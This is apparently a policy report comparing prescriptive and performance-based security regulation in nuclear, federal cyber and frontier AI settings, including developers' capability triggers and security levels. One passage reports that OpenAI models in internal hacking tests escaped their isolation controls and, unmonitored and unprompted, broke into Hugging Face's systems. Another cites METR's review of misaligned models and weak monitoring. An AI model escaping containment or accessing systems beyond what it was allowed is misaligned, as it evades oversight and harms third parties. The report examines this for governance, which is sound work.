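These failures happened under the performance-based approach, but all three offences were breaches of the company's own security plan, which ONR had approved. Performance-based rules usually become enforceable this way, because an approved plan binds the operator. Inspectors can then use the plan much like a list written by the operator.

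Two of the offences were also the kind a checklist catches most easily, because the only question is whether an authorised tester came that year. ONR knew about the failings for a long time and says the company did not respond effectively to its interventions and guidance. One of the missed checks dates from March 2021 or earlier, at least three and a half years before the fine. A stricter list would not have helped much if enforcement had been just as slow.

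The Sellafield case is a good argument for the combined approach. The IAEA says a state might prescribe measures for some subjects, such as the protection of sensitive information, and let the operator choose its own for the rest. A regulator could likewise require a yearly independent test of computer systems and let the operator decide how to pass it.

Progress since then has been slow. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that by November 2025 Sellafield had made enough progress on seven agreed outcomes for ONR to move it from the highest of three levels of attention on computer security to the middle one. The company has two more years to achieve five further outcomes, which it must do to return to routine supervision. EDF's nuclear generation business remained at the highest level.

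### What the British results can show

ONR's chief nuclear inspector published an annual report on the whole industry on 8 October 2026. The inspector found that computer security was improving at a basic level but that its overall maturity was still below what ONR expects, as quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). The inspector identified weaknesses in strategy, governance, risk management, reporting, resourcing, culture and leadership, but judged that the industry as a whole continued to operate safely and securely.

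An operator needs most of these skills to work out its own protection. Nine years after ONR introduced its principles, many operators apparently still lack some of these skills. A review of the principles led ONR to commission new training for executives, practitioners and specialists, which began only in May 2026. Performance-based rules let an operator respond quickly to a new threat, but only if it notices the threat and knows what to do about it.

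The finding does not show that prescription would have worked better. ONR judges "maturity" against its own expectations, and a demanding regulator can give low marks to a well-protected industry. American reactor rules are more prescriptive, and computer security is the largest source of findings there too. The comparison is weak because the two countries measure different things, but it suggests that computer security is hard to get right under either approach.

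Incident counts don't show which approach protects better either. According to ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector publishes annual review of industry performance* (2024), operators reported fewer of the more significant cyber incidents in 2023/24. This may have been a real improvement, but two years later ONR included reporting among the weaknesses it identified.

Britain is still trying to make its approach less prescriptive. In 2026 ONR published a policy on how inspectors use "relevant good practice", meaning established controls and standards, to judge whether an operator has done enough. According to a summary published with Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, the policy makes clear that the law does not prescribe these practices. Operators may follow them closely anyway, as they did with the model standards of 2012, because copying what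 an inspector already accepts is easier than defending something new. A small operator may also be safer with a good copy than with a poor design of its own.

A fair comparison would regulate some similar sites by list and others by result, then send the same mock attackers against all of them, before and after the attackers get better tools. Nuclear regulators oversee few sites and keep most results secret. They also tend to use performance-based rules where the stakes are highest, so comparing failure rates between existing sites would mislead in much the same way as the insurance claims.

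A country that changes its rules could at least run the same test before and after. The United States is in a good position to do so because it has published force-on-force results for every year since 2018. But the NRC plans to change the exercises at about the same time as the rules, so if the number of ineffective exercises falls, it will be hard to tell whether the guards got better or the tests got easier.

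## How can requirements change without rewriting the law?

Regulators who prescribe security measures need a way to update the list, and those who require results need a way to update the threat that operators test against. Legislatures are usually too slow to make these updates themselves, but they can pass a law that lets someone else make certain changes. Regulators update requirements in five main ways, which they often combine. The speeds in the table are approximate.

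| Mechanism | What sets off a change | Who decides | How fast it takes effect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered documents | New guidance below the law | The body that issues the guidance, and the regulator that adopts it | Months to years | Licences and approved security plans |
| Threat review | A fixed date, an attack or a new ability | The state | Weeks for a warning, much longer for building work | The operator must show that its protection still works |
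| Continually updated list | A new entry, or new facts about an old one | The agency that keeps the list | Days | A legal duty, sometimes backed by loss of a certificate |
| Continuous evidence | A reading outside agreed limits | The official who authorised the system | Hours to days | Loss of authorisation |
| Supervised trial | A technology nobody yet knows how to judge | The regulator and operators together | Months, and no rule changes automatically | None in the trial itself |

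### Broad duties above, detail below

A law can require an operator to protect its computers against the current threat, while a separate guide explains how. When attackers find a new method, only the guide has to change. An operator must follow the guide if the regulator makes it a licence condition, or if the operator's own approved plan includes it.

The hard part is deciding what belongs at which level, as the revision of INFCIRC/225 shows. Case Lackner wants the new text to work for at least ten years, but thinks nobody can predict which technologies will matter most in five to ten years, so she would keep the wording broad and name particular emerging threats only where unavoidable. Her edits are short; one would extend the paragraph on airborne attacks and attacks from a distance to cover those "involving new and emerging technologies, digital and otherwise".

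NTI also wants detailed methods in the lower-level guides, but it is more concerned about the recommendations having too little detail. It argues that they could then look like aspirations, and peer reviewers could not use them as a benchmark.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because NTI drew on Case Lackner's paper and repeats several of her edits almost word for word. The most useful difference concerns the duty to keep up with threats. Case Lackner would require states to review their protection regularly and take new technologies into account. NTI would add continuous analysis of threats, timely warnings to operators, and checks on how operators respond. A state could review its protection every eight years and still call that regular, but it could hardly claim to give timely warnings if it sent operators nothing for two years after an alarming AI test.

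NTI's extra detail is also unlikely to go out of date, because it describes a process and names no technology. A text meant to last ten years can specify who has to act and leave drones and AI models to other documents. NTI wants the lower-level guides to list threats that every nuclear power plant and Category I store should be able to withstand. These include a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders in more than one team, drones, cyber attacks, and plausible methods that nobody has yet used.

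The lower-level guides have less authority with states, and they may also change too slowly. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026), written after a workshop with 20 technical experts in October 2025, concludes that security problems from AI and internet-connected devices are developing faster than current national and international advice. It calls for non-governmental organisations and industry groups to help produce new guidance continuously. An industry group can publish quickly because it does not need dozens of states to agree, but an inspector cannot enforce its advice until a regulator adopts it.

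### Reviewing the threat

Without changing the law, a state can also change its design basis threat, which it can review on a schedule or after a triggering event.

AI hacking ability can grow several times over between annual reviews. A trigger can prompt a review sooner, but somebody has to notice the triggering event and agree that it counts. A state can use both methods, so that officials review the threat every year even if nothing triggers an earlier review. AI developers use measured abilities as triggers in their safety frameworks, and a state could do the same with AISI's test results.

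NTI proposes that the design basis threat should include abilities and tactics that attackers have already shown in the country or nearby. This works for a new kind of explosive or drone, but less well for software, because an open-weight model can reach the other side of the world within minutes of its release. For AI, the "plausible but not yet demonstrated" methods in NTI's baseline are a better guide.

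A regulator can impose new requirements by order before it changes its regulations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did after the attacks of September 2001. It ordered nuclear power plants to take interim security measures in February 2002. It ordered a stricter design basis threat in April 2003 and added the change to its regulations in 2007. Using orders saved years, but the new design basis threat still came nineteen months after the attacks, which would be slow at the current pace of AI.

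### A rule that points to a list

CISA's directive on software flaws reacts much faster because it separates the rule from the facts that the rule uses. Under US law, agencies must comply with such directives. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the vulnerable equipment?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit?
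- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the equipment or only partial control?

Each of the four questions has two answers, which makes 16 combinations. The agency answers the first question, and CISA publishes its answers to the other three for every numbered flaw. If attackers learn to automate an attack, CISA changes one answer, and the deadline can shorten without a new directive.

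The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least urgent flaws can wait until the equipment's next major upgrade. An agency can also change its deadline, for example by taking a machine off the internet.

When all four answers point to high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder. CISA's guidance suggests deciding within two hours of a flaw's listing whether this check is necessary. Staff then save evidence that would disappear when a computer restarts, install critical patches within a day, and report what they found within three days.

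CISA gave agencies until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and until 7 December to start using the new deadlines. This gave them 180 days to prepare for the three-day rule. Some deadlines in the catalogue were already short before then. On Tuesday 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until Thursday to patch flaws that hackers were already exploiting in PHP, a common programming language.

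Lawyers at Wiley Rein, an American firm, call the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They point out that the guidance does not deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or with flaws that have no patch. Faster updates can narrow the first gap but not close it. When there is no patch, an agency can disconnect the equipment, but that is a poor answer if the public depends on it.

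### Evidence that arrives all the time

A three-day deadline is of little use to an organisation that scans for flaws once a month, because a new flaw will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average.

In September 2025 the US defence department announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, the process it had used to approve computer systems. The department said the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The new process, called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, is meant to use automated monitoring to check throughout a system's life whether the system should stay approved. The announcement only describes what the department intends, so it isn't evidence of whether the new process finds more weaknesses.

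FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is moving the same way. FedRAMP 20x, its newer route to certification, relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents. In late 2025, FedRAMP introduced new rules for finding and fixing flaws under 20x, and it tried them on older services from February to May 2026. In a notice that June, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans that most older services use "insufficient" to meet CISA's directive. Tenable also warns of a significant gap between periodic scanning and the new requirements, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells tools for finding flaws.

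One of the new rules requires a cloud company to assume that attackers can automate an attack on a flaw unless the company has evidence that they can't. As models improve, attackers will be able to automate more attacks, so this assumption will become more accurate without any change to the rule's wording.

Unlike CISA's 2021 directive, FedRAMP's new rules also carry a real penalty. FedRAMP will revoke the certificate of any cloud service that still does not follow them after 7 March 2027.

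Nuclear sites could use some of this. At Y-12, an automatic report to the regulator would have revealed the broken cameras without an inspection. Even a reactor's shutdown system could send out its status through a data diode. But sensors report only what they are set up to measure, so a screen showing no faults can mislead as badly as a completed checklist. The collected reports would also show an attacker which equipment was broken, so the operator would have to protect them.

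### Supervised trials

Sometimes a regulator cannot write a good requirement because nobody knows what good practice looks like. In a regulatory sandbox, operators and regulators examine a new technology together before anyone applies to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a trial that ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and covered the use of AI to check images of welds for defects and to sort radioactive waste.

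The participants drafted parts of the argument an operator would have to make to the regulator. It rested on three claims: the requirements are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. A static checklist has no equivalent of the third claim. That claim was easier to support in the trial than it often would be, because each AI system did a single task and stopped learning after training. It would be much harder to support for a general-purpose model that its developer updates every few months.

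ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with the existing rules. This finding is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. ONR also concluded that Britain's goal-setting approach suits AI better than stricter rules would. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion, since ONR runs the British system and did not test the same uses under another one.

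Trials like this take a lot of staff time. The British government's fund for regulators' AI projects provided up to £3.6 million in total, and ONR says similar work needs dedicated funding. The seven-month timetable also gave suppliers and other experts less opportunity to take part.

ONR's trial was about AI that operators want to use. A regulator could use the same format to study how attackers might use AI. It would give a developer and several operators the documents of a fictional site and see what a model can work out from them.

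### One update from start to finish

The following case is invented, and all its times and results are assumptions. A state has a plant with Category I material and a body that tests AI models. Its law already lets the regulator send threat notices and order interim measures.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Testers give a new closed model the public documents of a made-up site. In 9 of 10 runs, it works out that the fence sensors and the vault alarm report through the same network cabinet. The previous model did so in 1 of 10. |
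| 10 | A second team gets similar results with a different made-up site. |
| 14 | The regulator sends operators a confidential threat notice and gives them three weeks to reassess their sites. |
| 35 | The plant's staff find that an old licence application and a contractor's brochure together reveal the same weakness at their site. |
| 37 | Guards start watching the cabinet day and night, and a temporary radio link gives the vault alarm a second route. |
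| 60 | In a test, the regulator's team switches off the cabinet while extra guards protect the site. The guards take 11 minutes to reach the vault and needed to be there in 8, because the radio alarm sounded in an empty office. |
| 67 | The operator has moved the receiver. In a second test, the guards arrive in 7 minutes. |
| 480 | A permanent second cable is ready, and the operator ends the extra guard duty. |

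The second team uses a different site because the first might have been unusually easy. The regulator's notice describes the ability as well as the model, since other models will soon have it too. The contractor also takes down the brochure, but copies may survive, so the operator still has to fix the weakness.

The plant can start its interim measures within two days because the law lets operators add protection first and report it afterwards. They need permission only to remove protection. Without the test on day 60, everyone would have believed that the radio link worked.

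The plant has working interim protection 67 days after the first result. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated for hacking tasks, the plant would be ready before an attacker could run a comparable model without safeguards. If every step took twice as long, the plant would need 134 days, which is longer than the four-month low end of that estimate.

The permanent cable takes much longer, and the interim measures have to last until it is in place. Watching one cabinet around the clock takes about five guards, allowing for holidays and sickness. At an assumed £60,000 each per year, the 443 days of extra duty cost about £364,000.

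For lower-category sites that work from a list of measures, the regulator adds one item requiring that fence and vault alarms not depend on the same cabinet. At its next yearly review, the state also adds the new ability to the design basis threat so that designers of future plants account for it.

### Will operators know what the law requires?

An operator that has to follow changing notices may not know what the law will require next year, or whether it could be punished for breaking a rule that no legislature approved.

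Cloud companies in FedRAMP had this problem in 2026. They had expected the new rules to become compulsory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's directive, FedRAMP moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. A company that had planned to use the full grace period lost almost ten months. It had some warning, because FedRAMP had first published draft rules in August 2025.

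A state can reduce the uncertainty by setting out in law who may change a requirement, on which subjects, with how much notice and with what right of appeal. CISA's four questions also reduce uncertainty, because an agency can prepare for each possible deadline before the next flaw appears. An agency can also ask CISA for help when a patch would cause severe difficulty. But some uncertainty remains, because information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify, as lawyers at Wiley Rein note.

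They also warn that people may mistake CISA's deadlines for a timetable that every organisation should follow. This is a real risk because CISA's acting director has encouraged others to adopt similar measures, and the deadlines may spread through government contracts. A nuclear operator that applied them unchanged to reactor controls could do more harm than good.

### Do the costs and the rules only grow?

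Constant change costs money even when no attack comes, because staff must read the notices, run the scans and repeat the tests. The hypothetical plant spent a third of a million pounds guarding a cabinet. A regulator can limit the cost by asking for rapid changes only where the stakes justify them. Spending on guards is easier to justify at a site with Category I material than at a store of ordinary reactor fuel.

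Officials also have a reason to add rules and never remove them, because people blame them for a successful attack but seldom for an unnecessary guard. Fingleton criticized the British radiation targets partly for this kind of tightening.

Rules that are easy to change can also become looser, as CISA's did for minor flaws. Because of the NRC's cuts to security inspections, American nuclear operators have little reason to fear that requirements will only tighten.

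A regulator can give each interim measure an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it. However, a useful measure could lapse because nobody renewed it in time. For Category I material, it is safer to set a fixed review date and keep the measure in force until the regulator decides.

### Can a hurried change do more harm than the attack?

On 17 November 2026, the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, began to fail. By evening the NSA had closed its headquarters to most employees, Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. It then staggered their return because logging in put the most strain on the network. The disruption lasted three days.

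Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's network outage on PHP maintenance. In an interview quoted by Matishak (2026) in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, he said some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched them. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The staff may have been patching the flaws that CISA had listed three weeks earlier.

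The outage shows that a security patch can disrupt even a highly expert agency. It is weaker evidence against short deadlines. CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems, so the three-day rule did not bind the NSA's classified network. Nobody has shown that haste caused the failure, and a patch that stops a system from restarting may do the same a month later if staff have not used the time to test it. An unnamed source told Matishak that classified national security work continued throughout.

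More such failures are likely. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations are racing to patch flaws found by AI tools, and that this rush can itself cause problems. It was still unknown on 18 November whether AI had found the PHP flaw. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the month's outages at the NSA, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere were connected.

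How quickly an agency should patch a system depends mainly on how exposed the system is. Suppose the agency can patch today or spend 11 days testing first. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm and a failed patch 10. Testing cuts the chance of a failed patch from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, so it saves 0.8 units of expected harm. On a system open to the internet, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a successful attack each day, the wait adds about 5.4 units of expected harm, so the agency should patch at once. On an isolated system where the daily chance is a hundred times smaller, the wait adds about 0.06 units, so the agency should test first.

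These numbers are invented, but they show why CISA was right to make exposure one of its four questions. The case for testing is often stronger in a nuclear plant, because a failed patch could disable equipment the plant needs for safety, and the update can carry malware past the plant's barriers.

An operator also has options between patching a flaw at once and leaving it open. FedRAMP lets cloud companies block the route to a flaw first, and they may not need the full repair once attackers cannot reach the flaw from the internet or automate the attack. A plant could similarly disconnect a vulnerable system, test the patch on a copy, and then install it on one of two backup systems while the other keeps running.

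Designers can make the choice easier before the plant opens. Case Lackner and Zarka consider it unrealistic to prevent every cyber attack on highly digital plants. They would focus on keeping digital systems from affecting the fundamental safety functions and on returning the plant quickly to safe, stable operation after an incident. The operator of such a plant can more safely take a few extra days to test a patch.

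## How do security tiers for AI developers work, and have they kept up?

Unlike plutonium, AI models usually become more capable with each release, so their developers have to protect them better even if the thieves stay the same. Developers mainly need to protect a model's weights (its trained parameters), because a thief who has them could run the model without safeguards or publish it.

Developers decide how much security a model needs by evaluating what it can do. If the model reaches a capability trigger, a measured ability that requires stricter security, they apply the protections set for that trigger. METR compares twelve companies' published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

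Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed them, but that the company thought its next models might. Anthropic therefore prepared the protections early and released Claude Opus 4 with them in May 2025, before anyone had proved that the model needed them.

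### Five levels, defined by the attacker

Much of the industry's language for security levels comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, an American research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. They then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

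| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Where Google and Anthropic use it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No trigger |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Google's "2+", with extra measures, for weapons, hacking and manipulation |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google, for models that have sped up AI research |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers | Google, for models that can replace AI researchers; Anthropic, as a recommendation to the industry |
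| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations | No trigger |

The levels work like a set of ready-made design basis threats, except that an AI developer chooses its own attacker from the table.

RAND also suggested measures for each level but warned that they "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google adopts the goals and leaves the measures open, so its scheme is closer to a performance-based approach than to a checklist.

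In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what SL5 would require, in a form its writers can update. Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways that knowledge can leak and notes that a brief conversation can be enough. It proposes a separate set of five levels because ideas can't be secured the same way as files.

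### What the three companies require

The frameworks compared here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but it was still applying the existing triggers in September.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
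|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; AI that could carry out serious sabotage; automated research | Weapons; hacking; manipulation; faster AI research; fully automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement |
| Security | ASL-3 or better for weapons; roughly SL4 recommended to the whole industry for new weapons and automated research | 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the trigger | Security controls at High; safeguards during development as well at Critical |
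| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases | An internal "governance function" | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee |
| If protection is late | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Google can accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate | No release at High, and safeguards needed to continue development at Critical |

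Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It thinks developers should have security close to SL4 if a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to help policymakers prepare. None of its four triggers is about hacking, where AISI has the clearest evidence of rapid growth in ability.

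Google recommends only level 2+ for models that reach its hacking trigger, which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defences would limit the damage and that stricter security would slow innovation too much. This argument depends on defenders getting comparable tools quickly and installing the fixes. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so 2+ looks low for a model that can break into well-protected networks by itself.

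Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. But a more skilled thief could steal the model and publish it, making it available to everyone. Google's actual security may exceed the level it recommends.

A model triggers SL3 once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, so the stricter security could come after the acceleration has begun. Google tries to avoid this with earlier "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer assessment and a response plan.

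Google can also accept security below the recommended level if it at least matches what other developers give similar models. If two companies with SL2 security each built a model that calls for SL4, each could cite the other's security to justify staying at SL2. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

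In 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, according to the news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, given the model's current and expected capabilities, and put suitable measures in place. The Act also directs the AI Office to encourage revisions of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge.

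California's SB 53 leaves the level of security to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Sellafield Ltd, like an AI developer under SB 53, was held to its own security plan, and a court fined it for breaching that plan. But the British regulator had approved Sellafield's plan, while SB 53 does not require any official to approve a developer's framework. A developer can weaken a commitment, explain why, and then comply fully with the new version.

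The frameworks in the table may also not be the documents companies use to comply with the law. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its own that May, and says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could therefore drop one of these extra promises without breaking the law.

### What happened when models reached the triggers

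OpenAI's Critical trigger affected the company's training in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the trigger for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold.

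Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company slowed down based on preliminary evidence, which is how a trigger should work.

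But OpenAI did not have the protection that the trigger called for ready in advance. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI had to settle much of that response while it was already developing the model.

The first step, evaluation, had failed as well, and in a graded system a wrong grade leads to the wrong level of protection. During internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained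 this by saying OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was initially withholding its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Two weeks later, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). One of the main findings was that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. A finding of substantial acceleration would have called for SL3.

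Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own research. Its trigger for automated research is met if AI progress doubles in speed, the company thinks automation may plausibly be a major cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one year. For example, if computing and efficiency each normally triple in a year, normal yearly progress is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and progress at double speed is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

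On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met this trigger. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the trigger, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about the direction of the company's research, not that model alone.

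The announcement did not commit Anthropic to SL4. Under its policy, the company's own plans at this trigger include ambitious security research and better records of its AI development. If a risk report on a model past the trigger leaves out important information, an outside expert must also review the full version. Anthropic would have to delay development as needed if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model. That condition is unlikely to apply, because OpenAI and Google are level with Anthropic or close behind.

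### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and in October METR published an assessment of the section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

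This is only temporary reassurance, because limited ability is the one protection that Anthropic removes by building better models.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out five days before the November announcement. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the company recognised the crossing about four months late.

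METR had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions. Such a review is much better than relying on Anthropic's word, but weaker than a nuclear inspection because METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything.

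### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the policy's original version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the next level's protections were not ready.

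Version 3.0 removed that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The triggers had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

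Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose and that changing the promise openly was more honest.

Anthropic's main argument for changing the policy is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it made the change.

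The argument depends on what a pause would achieve. If competitors would take the lead, a pause might reduce one company's contribution to the risk but leave the total almost unchanged, or even raise it. But a pause could persuade a government to act or give competitors a reason to slow down. The promise to pause was also valuable partly because it required a sacrifice. Any company in a race, even the least careful, can make the same argument for continuing.

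The decision was one of the complaints behind a public statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised in November 2026. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

Less than nine months after removing the promise, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research trigger. Under the old policy, the company could then have had to either show that its protections were adequate or stop. Outsiders can't tell which it would have done, because earlier versions of the policy left the highest levels largely undefined.

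### Who should be able to loosen the rule?

The company that has to meet these security requirements also revises them as the technology changes, and it has the strongest reason to do so when a requirement becomes expensive to meet. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, so outsiders can look for revisions made at those times.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
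| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for good tests | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Misuse by users is a greater danger than theft by a few employees | Looser |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | One company cannot control the total risk | Looser |
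| April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | None given | Stricter |
| July 2026 | The company must disclose when it removes material from a public risk report | Its previous report had already done so | Stricter |

The first two changes came as the rules began to impose practical constraints. Anthropic extended the testing interval after finishing a round of evaluations three days late. By AISI's faster estimate, AI hacking ability grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six, so more growth can go undetected between tests when the interval is longer. However, a good test every six months may reveal more than a hurried one every three months.

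Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its policy covers in the same month it first put ASL-3 into use. Previously, the policy excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. The company's explanation makes sense for biological weapons, where thousands of users might try to trick the model and few employees could steal it. But a single theft could release a copy without any safeguards, and insiders have been involved in nearly every well-documented nuclear theft.

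The July 2026 revision also made the automated research trigger harder to meet in one respect, because Anthropic would not count it as met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. Anthropic still declared the trigger met four months later, which is evidence against the suspicion that it changes triggers only to avoid meeting them.

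The companies reasonably object to demands for fixed promises, because a company that kept every early promise could spend heavily on the wrong danger and neglect a new one. They wrote the first frameworks in 2023, when most language models could do little beyond chatting, and some of their guesses were wrong. Anthropic originally required ASL-3 for models with a certain level of ability to copy themselves and survive without human help, then concluded that this level did not justify such strict protection. It also found that lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid".

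This is a reason to allow revisions, but the company does not have to be the one approving them. An AI developer, like the operator in the invented nuclear case, could be free to add protection but need an outside body's permission to remove any. That body would decide whether new evidence justifies lower security. Currently, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust.

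Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure their systems, and to strengthen the rules as AI improves. Either proposal would need officials or auditors who understand models that few people outside the company have used, and who can reach a decision before those models are replaced.

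## What can a state with few experts do?

A regulator that keeps adapting its requirements needs staff who can assess threats, judge an operator's case for its own security and interpret a new AI test. Many states have very few such staff. Prescribed measures are easier to write down, install and inspect, so states with few experts may depend most on checklists.

This is a problem for Case Lackner and Kara, who reject static checklists but accept that some states have less capacity than others. They write that few people anywhere are experts in both nuclear security and frontier AI. A rich state can hire from each field and put the two groups in the same building, but a regulator with eight staff who also license hospital X-ray machines can't do that.

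If this regulator oversees 25 sites and an inspector can check one site against a list of measures in a day, one inspector can check them all in 25 days. If a specialist needs six weeks to judge whether a site's own security design would stop an attack, one specialist would need 150 weeks, or about three years, to assess all 25. The first assessment would be almost three years old by the time the last was finished.

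### Where experts are scarce

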